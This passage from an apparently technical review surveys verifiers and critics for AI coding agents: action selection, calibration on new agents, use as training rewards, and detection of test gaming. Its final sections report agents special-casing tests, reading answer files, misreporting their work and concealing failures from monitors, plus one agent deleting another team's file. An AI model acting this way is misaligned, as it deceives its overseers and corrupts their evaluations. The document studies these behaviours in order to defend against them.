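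With a 30-billion-parameter policy model, this raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 63.5% to 71.2% and the average time per task from 22 to 37 minutes. Making several full runs in parallel solved 69.9% and took 64 minutes. The 1.3-point lead over parallel runs is too small to be reliable, but the time saving is large. With a 4-billion-parameter policy model, guidance gained only 1.8 points over a single run. Han and colleagues suggest that guidance helps stronger policy models more, probably because their proposals more often include a good action.

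### SWE-VERIFIER: comparing actions only when needed

Comparing several actions at every step is still expensive. *SWE-VERIFIER* uses a 4-billion-parameter verifier to decide when a comparison is worthwhile. The training data come from 500 successful runs by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5:

1. At each step of a run, weaker and stronger models propose five actions. The software removes near-duplicates.
2. It replays each remaining action from that step and records the output.
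3. GPT-5.6 reads the actions and their outputs, writes a checklist for the decision and scores each action from 0 to 1.
4. The verifier learns to give similar assessments without seeing the outputs, so it has to predict what each action will do.

The scored data covers about 30,000 actions from 6,000 steps. While the agent works, the verifier scores each action the policy model proposes. If the score is above a threshold, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, the policy model proposes alternatives and the agent executes the one the verifier scores highest.

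On the duration bug, the verifier might give a low score to submitting right after the existing tests pass, because the agent hasn't tried the command-line tool. An alternative action that runs the tool would then probably rank first.

The table shows results on the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Costs are relative to the agent alone.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
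|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Best of 3 finished runs, policy model as judge | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Every step, policy model as judge | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained 4B model | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, untrained 4B model | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
| Selected steps, trained verifier | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

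The trained verifier compared actions at only 3.4% to 3.6% of steps and improved both policy models by 1.7 points. Results varied by about a point between repeats, so either gain alone could be partly chance, but a gain on both models is more credible. With MiniMax, the untrained model achieved most of the gain, and training mainly reduced the number of comparisons. The thresholds for MiniMax were tuned on 202 tasks from the same benchmark.

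On those 202 tasks, the agent alone solved 68.5%. A simpler trained verifier, which outputs only a score, raised this to 72.3% when it compared actions at 0.5% of steps, but lowered it to 67.2% when it compared them at every step. The paper suggests that this drop occurred because the training examples contained very different actions, while a single policy model often proposes actions that differ only slightly. When MiniMax itself chose among the actions and the small verifier only decided when to ask it, the agent solved 73.3% at 1.29 times the original cost. When the small verifier did both jobs at the same threshold, the agent solved 72.0% at 1.24 times the cost.

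The timing of the comparisons may matter too. In a preliminary test, the agent solved 76.6% of all 500 tasks when actions were compared only as it was about to finish, and 75.0% when they were compared at every fifth step. Each figure comes from one set of runs, so the difference of eight tasks is only suggestive.

The paper's cost model explains why comparisons must be rare. Suppose reading accounts for 80% of the agent's cost, writing for 20%, and cached text costs a fifth of the normal price. If the policy model proposes three actions at a share *c* of steps, the cost becomes

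0.8 × (1 + 0.2 × 2*c*) + 0.2 × (1 + 2*c*) = 1 + 0.72*c*.

Comparing at every step therefore multiplies the cost by 1.72, and runs would have to become 42% shorter to make up for it. The largest reduction in the experiments was 19%.

This calculation and the table exclude the cost of running the 4B verifier. The verifier reads the history before every step, so it processes roughly as much text as the policy model, although with a much smaller network. A developer who rents hardware for it would pay more than the table shows.

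### Comparison with the near-chance early scores

Srinivasan et al. and Esfandyaridoulabi et al. found that early scores hardly distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task. CER's gain at step 20 seems to conflict with this, and its later timing is unlikely to explain the difference. In the Qwen3.5-9B runs that Yao et al. examined, the median first edit came at step 22 and the median first test of an edit at step 28. Many unfinished runs therefore contain no fix to judge at step 20.

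A more likely explanation is that CER uses more information. The critical studies mostly used small models to score each run alone, and CER's judge also did little better than chance when it scored runs alone. CER also had retrieved lessons, at least half of which came from the same repository. A monitor on an unfamiliar codebase would not have those.

The closest common measure is CER's 60.9% agreement with the tests during training, roughly equivalent to a within-task AUC of 0.61 after at most 40 steps. This is higher than the 0.50 to 0.56 in the critical studies, but CER drew its criteria from known results on the same tasks. Nobody has tested CER and a single-run monitor on the same prefixes.

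A modest signal is also more useful for choosing among runs than for stopping one. Stopping runs helps only with a much stronger signal, because every false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. A developer who has started eight runs and will continue only one has to drop seven anyway, so any ranking better than chance improves the choice. The gain still has to justify the compute used to start the seven extra runs.

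Choosing an action is a different problem from predicting the result of a run. Suppose one action leads to success 62% of the time and another 58% of the time. Always picking the first instead of the second raises the success rate by 4 points. But if we take one run with each action and exactly one succeeds, the successful run used the better action only (0.62 × 0.42)/(0.62 × 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.38) = 54% of the time. A critic that knew both success rates exactly would therefore have a within-task AUC of only 0.54 on such pairs.

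The gains from lookahead, SWE-TRACE and SWE-VERIFIER are thus compatible with near-chance predictions of the final result, and they don't show that the same scores would warn of a failing run. Zainullina and colleagues' critic gave successful runs higher scores on average, but a small gap already existed at the start, when its input was little more than the task description.

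## How verifiers fail with new agents, real users and optimisation pressure

A verifier learns from particular agents, tasks and definitions of success. Its scores can become unreliable when any of these changes. This can also happen when a developer trains an agent to get high scores, because training rewards the agent for exploiting the verifier's mistakes.

### From benchmarks to real users

Wang and colleagues trained one version of the OpenHands critic only on runs from SWE-Gym, a set of tasks with tests, and then applied it to the work of real users. It did about as well as guessing, with an AUC of 0.48 for predicting whether a project merged the change and 0.45 for predicting whether the agent's code survived. Another version, trained on code survival and rubrics, reached 0.69 for predicting survival.

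Several differences between the two settings could explain this. On a benchmark, the user makes one request, the agent works alone and tests judge the result. In real use, according to OpenHands, goals change during a session, and success often depends on whether the work gets through review. An unfinished fix fails on a benchmark, but a real user can ask for the rest. The first segment then counts as a success if its code survives. A critic that has learned from benchmarks to penalise incomplete fixes would rank that segment too low.

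Kept code is not always correct either, because a bug can survive if no reviewer notices it. Wang and colleagues therefore use survival as a noisy training signal, not as proof of correctness. They are also wary of user ratings, which can reflect surface impressions or accidental clicks, or come before anyone has found the bug. Survival may become less reliable once a critic is in use. If reviewers look less closely at changes with high scores, more of those changes will survive, and the next critic will learn from labels that the first one influenced.

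An AUC of 0.69 is also modest. At the threshold used in the paper, 60% of the segments that the critic accepted had survived in full, and it accepted 87% of those that survived. Critics that accepted practically everything were right 54% of the time, so about 54% of all the segments must have survived. For 100 segments, these rates imply:

| | Code survived in full | Some code changed or removed |
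|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts | 47 | 31 |
| Critic rejects | 7 | 15 |

The critic accepts about two thirds of the unsuccessful segments. When it is used, 60% of accepted work survives, up from 54% without it. A stricter threshold would raise that share further but reject more good work.

The remedy is to collect new labels from the people who will use the agent, but this is slow. If survival labels were as rare as in the OpenHands data, a team whose agent completes 1,000 segments a week would need more than two years to collect the 4,266 labels that Wang and colleagues used for training. Rubrics reduce the number of labels required, but someone still has to check that the rubrics predict success for the new users. Wang and colleagues warn that a critic may not transfer to other users or products and recommend monitoring the distribution of its scores. A change in the distribution is a reason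 to investigate, but the team needs new outcomes to tell whether the scores are still accurate.

### New policy models and scaffolds

Different agents fail in different ways, so a verifier that recognises one agent's failures may miss another's. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) ran three open models in six scaffolds on the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and classified all 1,100 failed runs by cause. The table shows four of the scaffolds with the model Qwen3-Coder-Next.

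| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Failures due to loops or exhausted budgets | Median model calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 63 | 32% | 119 |
| OpenCode | 61 | 51% | 110 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19 | 64% | 50 |
| SWE-agent | 22 | 95% | 169 |

A verifier that detected every loop and exhausted budget, but no other kind of failure, would catch 95% of one model's failures in SWE-agent but only 32% in OpenHands. It would also catch a smaller share of other models' failures in SWE-agent, 35% for GLM-4.7-Flash and 25% for Devstral-Small. Run length is no more reliable as a signal, because a length that is unusual in AutoCodeRover is normal in SWE-agent.

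The categories are somewhat subjective. Two Claude models classified each failure independently and agreed on 71% of them. One of the two then settled the disagreements. The scaffolds also had different step limits and timeouts, which accounts for some of the variation. But the largest differences are too big for labelling errors to explain, and in practice a verifier would also have to judge runs with different limits.

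*CURA* (2026) describes a similar contrast between two agents that operate a computer. One failed by repeating itself, and the other by misreporting what it had done, though its logs looked clean. The best warning sign for the second agent was how much text it wrote. *CURA* concludes that neither a fixed set of signals nor a fixed threshold carries over from one agent to another.

A verifier may also have learned to tell which model produced a run rather than whether the run fails, as the predictors in Shi and Assunção's experiments seemed to do. It may then give low scores to good runs from a new model that writes like an older, weaker one.

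A verifier trained on one family of models can miss signs of failure in runs by another. Liang and colleagues trained StopLoss on runs by GPT models. On SWE-bench Verified, its AUC was 0.622 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.561 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 5, prompted to judge the same excerpts from Sonnet's runs, reached 0.747, so the excerpts contained signs of failure that StopLoss had not learned to use. But Opus was too expensive to replace StopLoss. Monitoring 425 runs cost $127 with Opus and $0.44 with StopLoss, and using Opus raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

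### What recalibration can repair

If a verifier's scores have all shifted but it still ranks runs well, a new threshold is enough, as long as the developer sets it using runs on similar tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Liang and colleagues set StopLoss's threshold using 76 successful runs, 51 from SWE-bench Verified and 25 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. The earlier results showed that this single threshold was too strict for Verified and too loose for Pro. A separate threshold for each benchmark would probably have worked better, but it would have required more runs.

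*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined how often predictors become miscalibrated on a new agent. Cao used SWE-bench Verified runs by ten models and tested predictors on models whose runs were not in their training data. Each predictor made its decision when its confidence in success or failure reached 95%, and Cao compared that confidence with the actual results.

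When the same predictor judged two unseen agents, its errors typically differed by only about 2 percentage points for predictions of success and 4 for predictions of failure. The two clear exceptions were GPT-5-mini, whose chance of success the predictors overstated by about 14 points, and Claude Opus 4.6, whose chance of failure they overstated by about 11. These errors remained after Cao corrected for each agent's overall success rate, so a developer can't fix them just by knowing that rate. The pattern did not reappear on Terminal-Bench, so it may not be a lasting property of those two models. Developers need to check the predictor on each new agent because they can't know in advance which one will be an exception.

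Recalibration can't fix how the verifier ranks runs. With an AUC of 0.56, every threshold gives a poor trade-off between missed failures and false alarms, and the developer has to retrain the verifier on runs by the new agent. The developer can detect this risk early by holding all of one model's runs out of training and testing the verifier on them. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest holding out scaffolds as well, because a verifier that works on a new model in a familiar scaffold may still fail when both change.

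### Verifiers as training rewards

A developer can also use a verifier's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. But Shum and colleagues found that a verifier that is good at choosing among attempts can still be harmful as a reward. They compared two early versions of their verifier, A and B. Choosing among finished attempts with A raised the share of tasks solved by 4.7 points, and with B by 4.5. But A's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. Training with A as the reward produced steady improvement, while training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

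Choosing the best attempt hides the difference because it depends only on which run scores highest. Suppose a policy model attempts a task four times, and two verifiers like A and B score the runs. A common training method subtracts the group's average score from each run's score, then makes runs with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

| Run | Score from A | Score from B | A, minus average | B, minus average |
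|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, success | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.400 | +0.275 |
| 2, success | 0.80 | 0.30 | +0.300 | −0.325 |
| 3, failure | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.300 | +0.075 |
| 4, failure | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.400 | −0.025 |

Both verifiers choose run 1, so they look equally good. In training, A encourages both successes, while B discourages one of them and encourages a failure.

It is unclear whether B's lower AUC or its worse calibration caused the collapse, because the comparison didn't vary them separately. Shum and colleagues trained both verifiers on 20,000 examples. A's examples included two successes for every failure and came from several policy models and collections of tasks. B's had one success for every four failures, came from a single collection and included no runs by the policy model under test.

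A verifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless as a reward if its scores reflect only a task's difficulty. For example, a score that gives every run its task's success rate, as in the Django example, is perfectly calibrated, but every run at a task gets exactly the average score, so the policy model learns nothing. Shum and colleagues argue in an appendix that a perfectly calibrated verifier would, on average, change the policy model in the same way as the true results, but this isn't true in general. A developer should therefore measure within-task AUC before training with a verifier. Shum and colleagues report a pooled AUC, although they also show, for eight tasks with 32 runs each, that A separated successes from failures much better than B did.

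### Combining the verifier with tests

Shum and colleagues got the best results by combining SWE-RM, their final verifier, with executed tests. If *s* is SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, the reward is

- 1 + *s* if the tests pass;
- *s* if the run finishes but the tests fail;
- −0.5 + *s* if the run doesn't finish.

Runs that pass the tests get a reward of at least 1 and runs that fail get at most 1, so SWE-RM can never rank a failed run above a successful one. It mainly distinguishes runs with the same test result. This is useful when every run at a task fails, because the tests alone would give all the finished runs the same reward.

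The policy model trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. The 15-task difference could be chance, but the model trained with the combined reward also solved more tasks on four other benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tests and SWE-RM | SWE-RM alone | Tests alone | Poorly calibrated verifier alone |
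|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 22.4 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 35.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 21.0 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 20.0 | 18.8 | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 32.5 | 31.3 | 30.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests on these four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, training with it brought faster progress than the tests did at first, but weaker results later. The verifier in the last column, trained on only 5,000 examples, was comparably good at choosing among attempts, but the model trained on its scores solved only about half to two thirds as many tasks as the one trained on test results.

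A reward can also become less accurate during training. As the policy model changes, it in effect becomes a new agent, whose runs were not in the verifier's training data. It also learns to do more of whatever the verifier overrates. *R2E-Gym* found that a verifier can put too much weight on an agent's own account of its work. A policy model trained with such a verifier may learn to write confident closing notes. Running tests on a sample of new runs throughout training would reveal this, because the verifier's scores would rise while the share of passing runs did not.

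### Choosing runs for fine-tuning

A developer can also use a verifier to choose which past runs a policy model should imitate. Wang and colleagues tested this in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, using the 3,673 segments with the highest critic scores.

| Training segments | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Chosen at random | 46.2% |
| Highest critic scores | 47.8% |
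| Code survived in full | 50.4% |

The critic's selection solved eight more tasks than the random one, which is too few to rule out chance. Selecting by actual survival solved 21 more. The critic's gain was probably small because it was used to pick about one segment in 41 from a pool of roughly 150,000. Picking so few segments, like choosing among many attempts, depends on the highest scores, where overrated work tends to be concentrated.

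When an observed outcome is available, it is probably better to select segments by that outcome than by a prediction of it. But the critic can also score the 96% of segments that have no survival label. A developer could have people review the critic's top choices among those segments before training on them.

### Runs that game the tests

When labels are based on tests, every run that passes is labelled a success, even if the agent cheated. Suppose the only test for the duration bug uses the text "1h 30m". An agent could add a rule that returns 90 for exactly that text and leave "2h 15m" broken. A verifier trained on many such runs may learn to give higher scores to patches with these special cases.

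Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution or reading a file that contained the answer. If a developer trained a verifier on those results, more than a third of the runs labelled as successes would be mislabelled. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the cheating but did not end it. Rates may differ on coding tasks, but the same kind of cheating is possible. SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, but the original fixes are public, and NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example from SWE-bench Verified in which agents found information they should not have had.

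The cheating rate also varies greatly between models. In early December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, covered 20 models in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes more than gaming tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a file that another team was using.

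These rates suggest that the number of false labels in a coding dataset depends heavily on which agents' runs the developer collects, though they don't show what that number is. Logs from an agent that rarely cheats contain fewer false labels, but they give a verifier few examples of cheating to learn from.

Cleaning the labels is difficult because no detector finds every case of cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search logs for cheating and compares the model's findings with cases that people identified. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but says its search may have missed others. In a training set, each missed case remains labelled as a success.

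A verifier's accuracy on ordinary failures doesn't show that it can detect deliberate concealment. Loops, skipped tests and unfinished edits are visible partly because the agent isn't trying to hide them. An agent trying to mislead its reader may leave none of these signs, and a verifier might even take a tidy log as evidence of success. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of real cases, includes five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so the information needed to catch it was still there, but a verifier trained on ordinary failures may not be able to use that information.

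### Tests and reviews that are harder to fool

Better tests prevent some of these mistakes. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds:

- An end-to-end test uses the software as a user would. For the duration bug, it would run the command-line tool and find that it still returns 60.
- A property test checks a general rule on thousands of generated inputs. It could write random numbers of minutes as text, convert them back and compare the results. A rule that handles only "1h 30m" would fail almost immediately.
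- A differential test gives the old and new versions the same inputs and looks for unexpected changes. This would show whether the fix had broken any format that used to work.

Such tests can check a finished run and provide more accurate labels for the next verifier. They work best when the agent can't edit them.

To test whether a verifier recognises cheating, a developer needs runs known to contain it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted shortcuts in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. The tasks were built to measure agents, but the same runs could test a verifier. If the verifier scores runs that used a shortcut as high as honest successes, it can't tell them apart. A good result would show only that the verifier recognises shortcuts similar to the planted ones.

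Human reviewers can find kinds of cheating that nobody planned for, although Efroni notes that people can be unreliable at this too. Reviewers should focus on the highest-scoring runs, because those are the ones a developer will accept or use for training. If a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen high-scoring runs and finds no cheating, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of high-scoring runs contain cheating the reviewer would recognise. If the rate were 3%, the chance of finding none in 100 runs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%.
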